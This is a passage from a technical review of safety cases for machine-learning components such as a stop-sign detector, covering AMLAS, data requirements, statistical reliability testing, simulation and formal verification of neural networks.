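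According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, recommends deriving requirements partly from the definition of the input space and from shortcomings that appear in operation. For example, a report of cars missing signs half covered in snow should lead to a new requirement, since snow is not among the conditions in MLR2.

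### Requirements on the data

A network learns its task from data, so stage 3 sets requirements on the data as well. AMLAS groups them under four properties.

**Relevance** is how well the data match the place where the network will work and the equipment it will use. In the example, the images must resemble those from the car's camera and show only signs found on UK roads. The available images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The engineers remove the signs not found on UK roads and argue that the two cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution. The eye-disease networks in the previous section varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera, which is a reason to test that argument on images from the car.

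**Completeness** is how well the data cover the conditions in the requirements. The stop-sign example needs images of every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2, up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues give a larger example, in which 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. They accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and require the engineers to list the gaps and explain why each is tolerable. The stop-sign team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. It must then show that the network responds to synthetic rain as it does to real rain.

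**Accuracy** concerns the labels and how people collect and process the data. Each box has to contain the whole stop sign, even where a branch hides part of it. The engineers train the people who draw the boxes, then check a random sample of their work. Label quality can matter a great deal. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

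**Balance** concerns whether the data contain enough of each kind of case. In the example, the data should include equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. Warnings about particular animals are rare, so the engineers merge them into one class, and they discard surplus speed-limit signs. Merging evens out the numbers partly by redefining the classes. This is harmless for stop signs but would matter if the car had to distinguish deer from ducks. Equal classes can also hide other imbalances. Hawkins and colleagues mention a system for detecting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

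Stage 3 is usually weakest in linking these properties to safety. Nobody can yet calculate from "95% of frames" how many foggy images the training set needs. Paterson and colleagues list the safety justification of the four properties as an open question.

Under AMLAS, the developers also don't see the verification data, which are the images used for the final test. They compare candidate networks on separate internal test data. If they saw the verification images, they could add each one the network failed on to the training set. The network would then pass on those images but might still fail on similar ones.

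### Claims that hold for one set of parameters

In stage 4, the engineers train many candidate detectors with different parameters. From those that pass the internal tests, they choose one with a good trade-off between missed signs and false detections. They then claim that the network type, development process and parameters are all appropriate for meeting the requirements.

The evidence for all three is the development log, which records decisions such as starting from a network that already worked in an autonomous truck. A log can show that the engineers chose sensibly, but not that the resulting parameters are right. The 50 image classifiers in the previous section came from a single training procedure and could have shared a log, yet they performed very differently on pixelated images. The claim about the parameters therefore depends on tests of the chosen network, and its usual weakness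 is that engineers support it with a description of the process instead.

Stage 5 provides those tests. A separate team collects difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. It also adds artificial fog in steps from 0 to 1 and records the level at which the mAP drops below 0.90, which is 0.5 in the example. The engineers can argue that the network is robust enough if fog at that level is thicker than any the car should normally meet. They must therefore establish what real fog density 0.5 corresponds to, which is the weak point of many such tests.

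When a team adds mathematical proofs about the network, AMLAS requires a further claim that the formal model, the mathematical description used in the proof, sufficiently represents the network and its environment. For example, a proof that uses last week's parameters may be correct but apply to a different network from the one in the car.

In Stage 6, the engineers move the detector to the car's computer. A lighter software library there rounds the detector's weights, so they repeat the verification tests on that computer. The claim at this stage is that any differences from the hardware and software assumed during development do not compromise the safety requirements. This claim fails most easily when nobody has recorded a difference, such as a newer version of the library. The engineers also plan how to monitor the detector in use and how to respond when an assumption no longer holds.

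All of these claims concern particular parameters, but the top claim in the AMLAS pattern doesn't identify them. Paterson and colleagues suggest filling its blank with "the object detection component", a phrase that would still fit after the network was retrained. The diagram would then look as complete as before, but much of its evidence would describe the old network. The pattern attaches the network as context to some lower claims, but that context doesn't apply to the deployment branch.

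The top claim should therefore name a frozen, identified parameter file. For example:

*Stop-sign detector 4.2 (deployed file with fingerprint 9c1e…), running on computer H with library version L and a confidence threshold of 0.6, meets SR1 to SR3 within version 3 of the operational design domain.*

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from every bit of the file. In practice, changing a single weight changes the code. Engineers can store the trained model's fingerprint with its test results and proofs, and the deployed model's fingerprint with the integration tests. An assessor can then check that the evidence is for the same networks as those in the car, and the car can check the file each time it starts. The fingerprint identifies the network but does not show that it is safe, and a check at start-up won't catch a memory fault that later corrupts a weight.

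Naming the file also shows which work to repeat when it changes. The hazards and requirements can stay as they are, but the claims about learning, verification and deployment need new evidence. Salay and colleagues designed their argument to limit this work. When the detector changes, engineers measure its miss rates again on the same test images, and the higher-level figures follow automatically from those rates. But if engineers use those images to choose between many versions, the images gradually become a second validation set.

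### Other ways to divide the argument

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, criticise AMLAS because its evidence is expensive to produce, it focuses on development over operation, and it relies on manual work with few supporting tools. Their structure divides a self-driving car's safety case into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. Within these phases, engineers examine each step under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. They also record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be wrong, next to the claims. The headings make it harder to overlook a subject, but an entry under every heading doesn't show that the evidence is strong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the framework they build on still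 lacks good ways to measure confidence and handle remaining doubts.

Another kind of template divides the case by the reason for accepting the risk. One branch is the argument that the network meets a numerical target, such as missing no more than one stop sign in 200, with a stated level of confidence. The other is the argument that the makers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Both are necessary, because a detector can be as good as anyone could reasonably make it and still be too dangerous to use. Separating them also makes clear which claim the evidence supports. Careful training, for example, supports the second argument but cannot show that the network meets the target. The first argument has a gap because engineers have little operating experience against which to check a numerical target, and the second because they don't yet know which combination of measures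 reduces risk most. Some templates build the whole case around an estimated probability of failure.

Contract-based arguments state what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. Paterson and colleagues credit Burton and colleagues with applying the idea to learned components, so that engineers can verify a system one part at a time. Salay and colleagues also use it, since their limit on crashes caused by the detector holds only if the rest of the car works as designed. The stop-sign contract might assume a clean lens, 10 frames a second and a top speed of 50 km/h. If the makers later raise the top speed to 80 km/h, the sign appears in only 36 frames, and the engineers can see at once which assumption no longer holds. A contract cannot protect against the failure of an unwritten assumption. Salay and colleagues include a separate allowance for crashes outside their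 listed hazards, but they do not give it a value in their worked case.

Habli and colleagues propose a whole-system structure, the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), that puts AMLAS inside a larger case. The top level is an ethical argument about who gains from the system and who bears its risks. Beneath it, a system argument covers hazards, backup equipment and human oversight, both within and outside the intended operating conditions. AMLAS supplies the part about the network. For the self-driving car, the system argument could include a map that already shows the stop signs, which might justify a less demanding requirement on the detector. Habli and colleagues admit that engineers have few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements, and see an urgent need for case studies on real AI systems.

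Two templates from 2026 address newer kinds of AI. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted their claims, arguments and evidence into types that engineers can combine. They focus mainly on generative systems and on agents, which act with some independence, and their case study is a government tool for evaluating tenders. They also warn that when a product depends on a model run by another company, that company may update it without notice. The product's makers can then no longer freeze what they assessed. A stop-sign detector stored in the car avoids this problem, as long as its supplier cannot replace the frozen parameter file remotely without the car maker's approval.

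*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers cars that take spoken or written instructions from passengers. In such a car, a network can recognise every stop sign and still cause a crash by obeying an instruction to drive on. Yu and colleagues argue that earlier methods overlook this hazard. They add one pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones, each divided by situation, such as overtaking or reversing. They have applied the patterns to only one research system, SimLingo, in a driving simulator, and expect other engineers to find and repair gaps.

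## Statistical evidence from testing and operation

Suppose the engineers test their stop-sign detector on 200 signs and it finds all of them. The requirement allows one miss in 200, and they need a longer test to show that the detector meets it. A detector that misses one sign in 200 on average has a 37% chance of finding all 200, and one that misses one in 100, twice the allowed rate, still has a 13% chance.

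### The zero-failure rule

If a network fails on each input with probability p, and the failures are independent, it gets through N inputs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. To claim a limit on p with 95% confidence, engineers find the p that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ N ≈ 3/N

For a limit of one miss in 200 signs, the detector has to find 598 signs out of 598. If the engineers decide beforehand to allow one miss, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the test grows to about 950 signs. The 95% refers to the test, which a detector with a miss rate at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20. For a system that runs continuously, T hours without a failure support a claim of at most 3/T failures per hour. Testing can support some strict targets. For example, SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, which 30,000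 demands without a failure would support.

The p in this rule is an average over the inputs that the network meets in use:

p = ∫ [1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0] × Op(x) dx

The operational profile, Op(x), gives the probability of meeting each input x. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, point out that ordinary accuracy testing assumes the test set follows this profile. A balanced test set with equal numbers of every road sign doesn't follow it.

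The result also applies to only one set of parameters. Hours from every car that runs the same parameter file count toward the same total, but a retrained network has its own p, and using the old hours as evidence for it requires a separate argument.

The makers must also notice failures in order to count them. In a test, they can find misses by checking the output against the labels, but on the road a missed sign at an empty junction may leave no trace. If they notice only one miss in ten, a record of N signs with no noticed misses supports an upper limit of 30/N on the miss rate, instead of 3/N.

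### Correlated frames and rare conditions

A video of 1,000 stop signs, each visible for 57 frames, contains 57,000 frames. If the detector succeeds in all of them, applying the rule of three to frames gives an upper limit of one miss in 19,000 frames. Applying it to signs gives a limit of one miss in about 330 signs. The second limit is safer because frames of the same sign are not independent.

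For estimating an average, m frames with a correlation of ρ between them are equivalent to about m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent frames. With a correlation of 0.5, the 57 frames of one sign are equivalent to about two. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, avoid this problem by counting only one frame per object, taken when the object first becomes large enough in the camera's view (its "birth"). Different signs on one drive still share conditions such as the weather or a dirty lens, so even a thousand signs from one rainy afternoon provide only one sample of weather.

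Random sampling also tends to miss rare conditions. If one sign in 1,000 is half covered in snow, a random test of 598 signs has a 55% chance of containing no snowy signs. A detector that misses every snowy sign could pass, and the claim about its average would still be true, since those signs add only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate. To show that the detector finds 199 in 200 *snowy* signs, the engineers need 598 snowy signs, and they would have to collect about 600,000 signs at random to get them.

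It takes less effort to seek out snowy signs, test each condition separately and weight the results by how often each condition occurs. The overall miss rate depends heavily on these weights. A detector that misses 0.1% of clear signs and 20% of snowy ones misses 0.12% of all signs if one in 1,000 is snowy, but 2.1% if one in ten is.

Engineers have no good way to check that their data match the operational profile. For the EASA research project *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) tested methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative. None measured either property directly, and all needed careful interpretation by experts.

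### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this under the zero-failure rule takes three billion failure-free hours. Flying day and night, one aircraft would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 aircraft would need about 34 years.

The target is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Their paper asks what a clean test record can support if the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another t hours is

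t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without failure, and about one chance in 1,000 of another million. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. An assessor can start with a more favourable opinion of the system, but the conclusion then depends nearly entirely on that opinion. If the target is an even chance of surviving a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, the assessor must essentially believe that the system meets the target before the test begins.

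Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. For a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

One way round the problem that both papers considered is to extrapolate from the way a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. By that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was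 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. The usual trend models also assume that each repair works and does no harm elsewhere, which is a poor description of retraining a network.

A good development record isn't enough either. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

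Systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day in operation, tested at ten inputs a second, would reach its first failure after 1.3 years on average, even at their strict reliability target. An image network would need about 417 million independent, correctly labelled images for such a test, so the supply of images would limit testing more than computing speed would.

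Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on the reliability that anyone can assure for software, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their retrospective on the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can practically collect.

### Bounds on the gap between measured and true error

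Learning theory offers another way to limit a network's true error. A generalisation bound limits the gap between the error that engineers measure and the error the network would have over the whole operational profile. One kind uses the training data and a measure of how flexible the network is. EASA's *Concept Paper* of 2024 gives an example:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N]

N is the number of training samples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The dimension d is the largest number of inputs that networks of this design could label in every possible way, given suitable parameters. With d at one million, N at ten million and δ at 0.001, the bound is 0.55. A network with a training error of 1% could then have a true error of 56%, which is worse than guessing at random between "hand" and "no hand". Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 120 billion samples.

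EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large to use for neural networks, though it allows for sharper ones. Other bounds replace d with the norms of the layers. Galibert and colleagues warn that some of these norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so the network with the smallest value may generalise worse than others.

The second kind of bound ignores the network's flexibility and uses n fresh test samples. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

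gap < √[ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n]

With 100,000 test samples and the same δ, the bound is 0.006. A network that gets 1% of the test images wrong has a true error of at most 1.6%, however many parameters it has. If it gets none wrong, the zero-failure calculation gives a much tighter limit of 0.007% at the same 99.9% confidence.

The bound requires 100,000 labelled images that nobody used in development. It is valid only if the images are independent and follow the operational profile, the labels are correct, and the engineers froze the network before testing it.

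Reusing the test set is the easiest way to break the last assumption. If engineers test 1,000 networks trained beforehand and keep the best, the bound has to cover all 1,000 and rises only slightly, to 0.008. It rises much further if each result influences the next network. Suppose the engineers learn only whether each new version beat the last, and use that to decide what to try next. A thousand such rounds could lead to any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks, and covering them all raises the bound to 0.06, ten times the original figure. EASA warns that going back to change the data or the training may require a new test set. Cima and colleagues allow tests of several networks on one set, but only under careful control.

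### Adding up the input space

A plain test treats each image as a single pass or fail. Zhao and colleagues wanted to use more information, namely how the network behaves on inputs close to each test image. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into small cells. Inputs with different correct answers usually lie some minimum distance apart, so if the cells are small enough, everything in a cell has the same correct answer.
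2. Estimate how often operation will produce an input in each cell, Opᵢ, by smoothing the data collected so far.
3. Estimate the failure probability in each cell, λᵢ, by trying random inputs from it. The correct answer comes from labelled data in the cell. In an empty cell, it comes from a majority vote of the network's own answers. If a cell contains data with conflicting labels, its failure probability counts as 1.
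4. Multiply and add: p = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ. The uncertainties of the estimates combine into an upper limit on p.

Dong and colleagues' first example used points in a square, which 62,500 cells could cover. Covering every cell is impossible for images, because dividing the brightness of each of the hand detector's 1,024 pixels into ten bands would give 10¹⁰²⁴ cells. They therefore used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimated the frequencies in that smaller space. They then sampled small regions around reconstructed images.

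| Data and training | Error on the test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Small photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the networks rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds, because the estimate includes noisy versions of each image. Which network is safer depends on how much such noise the camera produces. The method assumes that every input within a small region is equally likely, but Dong and colleagues accept that real variations, such as changes in lighting, may follow other distributions.

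The low figures are suspect. If the test points in the square follow the operational profile, their 1.8% error rate is a fair estimate of p, and the estimate of 0.49% is much lower. The empty cells are a likely cause. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, its own vote makes the wrong answer count as correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this step fails where a network does worse than random guessing. Their upper limit for the square, 0.4899%, also looks too low. Their formula gives about 0.9% with the variance they report, and gives 0.4899% only if that "variance" is really a standard deviation.

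The best check of the method used a hospital tool with only 11 inputs, which was a decision tree rather than a neural network. The method's estimate agreed with the result from 100,000 plain random samples. Adversarial training reduced the mean average precision of a small robot vehicle that recognises five traffic signs from 0.99 to 0.80, and the estimates suggested that a drop this large can make a detector less reliable overall.

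Dong and colleagues also built safety-case templates on the method. They split the top claim, that object detection is safe enough, into claims about classifying an object, locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it. They develop only the classification claim, which states that the probability of a dangerous misclassification is below a required limit with a stated confidence. Four sub-arguments support it, one for each step of the method, and every assumption appears as a side-claim that the engineers must justify for their own system. In a stop-sign case, a reviewer could therefore challenge the vote in the empty cells without searching the mathematics for it.

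### Starting from partial knowledge

Engineers usually know something about a network before the final test. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it ordinarily needs a prior, a distribution of belief over every possible value of p. Few engineers could defend a full prior, and a convenient choice such as "all values equally likely" adds assumptions that may make the result too optimistic. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao et al., 2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference instead. The engineers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% sure that p is at most one in 10,000. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic result.

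Suppose they want to show that p is at most a looser limit L, given prior confidence θ that p is at most ε. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, and all the remaining belief just above L, where the network would be too dangerous but most likely to pass the tests. After n clean tests, the confidence that p is at most L is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

With θ at 90%, ε at one in 10,000 and L at one in 1,000, a thousand clean tests raise the confidence to about 96%. The zero-failure rule needs 3,000 tests for 95%, though that figure describes the test procedure, not how strongly the engineers believe the claim. If θ is only 50%, reaching 95% takes about 3,270 tests, so the prior knowledge doesn't reduce the number of tests needed.

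The method can be too cautious to be useful. If the engineers start out 90% sure of the same limit they want to show, no number of clean tests will raise that confidence, because the worst prior puts the other 10% just above the limit. The method also helps little with extremely high reliability targets. With L at one in a billion and ε ten times smaller, 100,000 clean tests raise the confidence from 90% to 90.001%.

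Its weakest point is the source of θ. Zhao and colleagues want to derive it from development work such as formal verification and careful training, but present this as an initial idea. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that engineers still disagreed about what following the practices for a given SIL proves about a system's reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics because the available methods were not trusted. The published theorems also assume independent inputs and an unchanging operational profile, and Zhao and colleagues list both as open problems.

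Some practitioners reject using probabilities for design faults because they think it wastes effort and invites self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that these critics also want better development practices, and that deciding which practices are better means asking how often the resulting systems fail. This is a reason to use probabilities, but it doesn't give a value for θ.

### Simulation

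A simulator can produce millions of labelled approaches to a stop sign, including some in snow, which removes much of the cost of a long test. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had already reduced this cost for ordinary software, and that the main doubts had shifted to the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer is right.

For a network, the images themselves are in doubt too. Let g be the share of real approaches that the simulator doesn't reproduce faithfully. If it presents all the others with realistic frequencies, then

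p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + g

Three million simulated approaches to a sign without a failure put an upper limit of one in a million on the detector's failure rate in simulation, but more runs do not reduce the difference between the simulated and real failure rates. If the sun is low behind the sign in one of every 10,000 real approaches, the simulator never generates that condition, and the detector always fails in it, then the real failure rate is at least one in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit from simulation.

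Dong and colleagues accept simulation as evidence if engineers can justify its fidelity, if it covers enough scenarios and if some real-world tests support it. They trained their underwater vehicle to recognise objects in one simulated pool and tested it in another. Changing pools guards against a network that has memorised its surroundings, but both pools came from the same simulator, so any fault in how it renders water would affect both. Many real-world tests may also be needed. Engineers need about 30,000 real approaches to have a 95% chance of encountering the low sun even once.

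## Formal verification over inputs and over parameters

A test, real or simulated, checks one input at a time. Formal verification can cover a whole region of inputs at once, including inputs that nobody has tried. A proof about a network has this form:

for every input x in region R, the output f(x) satisfies property P

For the hand detector, R might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a hand by at most two brightness levels in each pixel. P might be that the "hand" score exceeds the "no hand" score. Each of the 1,024 pixels can take up to five values, so R can contain more than 10⁷¹⁵ images.

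Small changes to many pixels can add up. Suppose a unit gives each of 1,024 pixels a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and every pixel changes by 0.01. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically shift the unit's sum by about 0.03. If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the sum shifts by 1.02, 32 times as much. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly, often in this way, to make the network give a wrong output. Attack programs calculate how the loss changes with each pixel, then move the pixels in the direction that raises it. A successful attack disproves the property, but a better attack might succeed after one fails, so a claim of input robustness over the whole region needs a proof.

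### How verifiers calculate bounds

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two middle units a and b, and an output y:

a = max(0, 2x), b = max(0, x), y = a − b + 0.3

The engineers want to prove that y is always positive. Three methods, each more expensive than the last, get progressively closer:

1. **Interval bound propagation** passes a lowest and a highest value through each unit. It finds that a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so y could be as low as 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. This bound is too low because it combines a = 0 with b = 1, and no single x produces both.
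2. **Linear relaxation** keeps track of how each unit depends on x by enclosing it between straight lines. Here b never rises above (x + 1)/2 and a never falls below 0.5x. Therefore y is at least 0.5x − (x + 1)/2 + 0.3 = −0.2, which is closer but still negative.
3. **Branch and bound** splits the problem at x = 0. Where x is positive, a is exactly 2x and b is exactly x, so y = x + 0.3. Where x is negative, both units are zero and y = 0.3. The output is at least 0.3 in both halves, which proves the property.

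A verifier may need to split every unit that can switch between zero and a positive value within the region into two cases. A hundred such units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of them because they stop splitting a branch as soon as its bounds prove the property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in this annual contest combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

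### When a verifier gives up

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown", which means that it ran out of time or that its bounds were too loose. A tool that stopped after the second step above would return "unknown" even though the property is true. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

Unknown results, such as timeouts, can make it impossible to rank two networks by robustness. For one of the contest's benchmarks, Kaulen trained image classifiers to withstand changes of two brightness levels per pixel, then gave a leading verifier up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The verifier proved that the standard network was correct under all such changes for 66.0% of the images, and it timed out on 6.6%. For a wider network, it proved this for 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The standard network is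 therefore robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of the images and the wider one on between 60.3% and 74.6%, so either could be more robust. A safety case should count unknown results as failures until someone resolves them.

Making a network more robust can also reduce its accuracy. When Kaulen trained the standard network to withstand eight brightness levels instead of two, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84% to 57%.

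For problems that ordinary verifiers cannot solve, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) offers answers that hold with at least 99% confidence. A safety case should label these answers as statistical evidence. If it relied on 100 of them, each with only 99% confidence, about one would probably be wrong.

### From ACAS Xu to image networks

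Much of this research began with ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the system's large lookup tables of turn advisories. Each network has 300 units, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proposed ten properties for these networks. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 cases. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, about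 a quarter of the total.

The contest now includes networks thousands of times larger. These are results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

| Task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate holds in every state within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advisories over ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
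| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate responds sensibly to changed sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
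| Photographs in 1,000 classes (VGG16) | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one and 150,528 pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every case for the largest network, partly because some cases changed only a single pixel. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks. Most of the weights in those networks are limited to +1 or −1, so this result may not apply to an ordinary stop-sign detector.

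The contest also included a simplified object detector, for which α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 cases. The property requires the detector to output at least one box with the correct class and enough confidence. This roughly matches SR1, which requires finding the sign, but does not cover SR3, which limits position error.

A verifier may itself have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases about small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while the next best tool reported 123, but ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed most cases with counterexamples, so false proofs could have gone unnoticed there. One remedy is for verifiers to output each proof in a form that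 a separate program can check, and the organisers hope to require this eventually. Even a correct proof may assume exact arithmetic, which real processors don't perform.

### Letting the parameters vary

All these proofs hold the parameters fixed. The same methods can also bound the effect of errors in the parameters. Take one neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.2, and a fixed bias of 0.1. Its output, before any nonlinear step, is

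0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.2

If each weight can be wrong by up to δ, the output can move by up to δ × (1 + 2) = 3δ. When δ is 0.05, the output stays between 0.05 and 0.35, but when δ is 0.1, it can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. The output is guaranteed not to be negative only if δ is at most 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.067.

Input errors have a different limit because the weights multiply them. Input errors of up to 0.1 move the output by at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.07, which leaves it at 0.13 or more. The neuron therefore tolerates weight errors of 0.05 and input errors of 0.1 separately, but if both occur together, the output can fall to 0.45 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 2.1 + 0.1 = −0.02. Separate certificates for the inputs and the weights therefore do not guarantee that the neuron tolerates both kinds of error at once.

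In 2020, Weng and colleagues published a method for certifying whole networks against weight errors. According to *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), the method adapts linear bounds designed for input changes so that they cover weight changes. It gives a radius within which no combination of weight errors can change the network's answer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest weight perturbation that changes a prediction.

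ModelStar, the method of Zubair and colleagues, keeps more information about where each error came from. For the neuron above, it would write the possible outputs as

0.2 + 1 × e₁ + 2 × e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the two weight errors. For a whole layer, each uncertain weight adds one such term, and the description is exact if the input is a single known image. ModelStar then carries this set of outputs through the remaining layers. Where a nonlinear step bends the set, it uses a slightly larger set with straight sides. Finally, it checks whether any point in the last set gives the wrong answer.

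The radii below are percentages of the difference between the layer's largest and smallest weights. All the layer's weights may be wrong at once, each by a different amount.

| Network and layer | Weights that vary | Radius | Proved by ModelStar | Proved by the 2020 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, first layer | 802,816 | 0.03% | 189 of 200 images | 52 of 200 |
| Photographs (VGG19), first fully connected layer | 102,760,448 | 0.01% | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
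| Digits (convolutional), first layer | 72 | 0.5% | 20 of 20 | Not applicable |
| Digits (convolutional), fifth layer | 73,728 | About 0.03% | 20 of 20 | Not applicable |

Zubair and colleagues reimplemented the 2020 method because its code was no longer available. ModelStar's extra precision also takes time, an average of two hours per image with a radius of 1% in the VGG19 layer.

These radii are small compared with the weight changes that engineers worry about. Rounding weights to 8 bits divides their range into 255 steps, so a weight can move by up to half a step, or about 0.2% of the range. That is more than six times the radius for the first layer of the digit network and 20 times the radius for VGG19. Rounding also affects every layer at once, while each result in the table covers changes to only one layer. A fault in the highest bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by about half the range,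 far more than any of the certificates for large layers cover. The networks may still work correctly under changes larger than the certified radii, because ModelStar overestimates the set of possible outputs and can fail to prove a property that holds.

Zubair and colleagues also tested an ACAS Xu network. Unlike the contest's proofs, which cover many flight situations with one set of weights, theirs vary the weights and fix the flight situation at the midpoint of each property's input ranges. *NNV3* (2026) describes a newer version of the software that ModelStar extends. This version can let inputs and weights vary together, but its bounds then become looser. Zubair and colleagues list better ways of combining the two as future work.

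### Comparing verified fog with real fog

A proof supports a safety claim only if its region covers what the system will meet in service. The stop-sign detector of Paterson and colleagues passed its tests in artificial fog up to level 0.5. Suppose the engineers go further and prove, for one photograph of a sign, that the detector finds the sign at every level t from 0 to 0.5. They model fog by blending each pixel with white:

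new pixel = (1 − t) × old pixel + t × white

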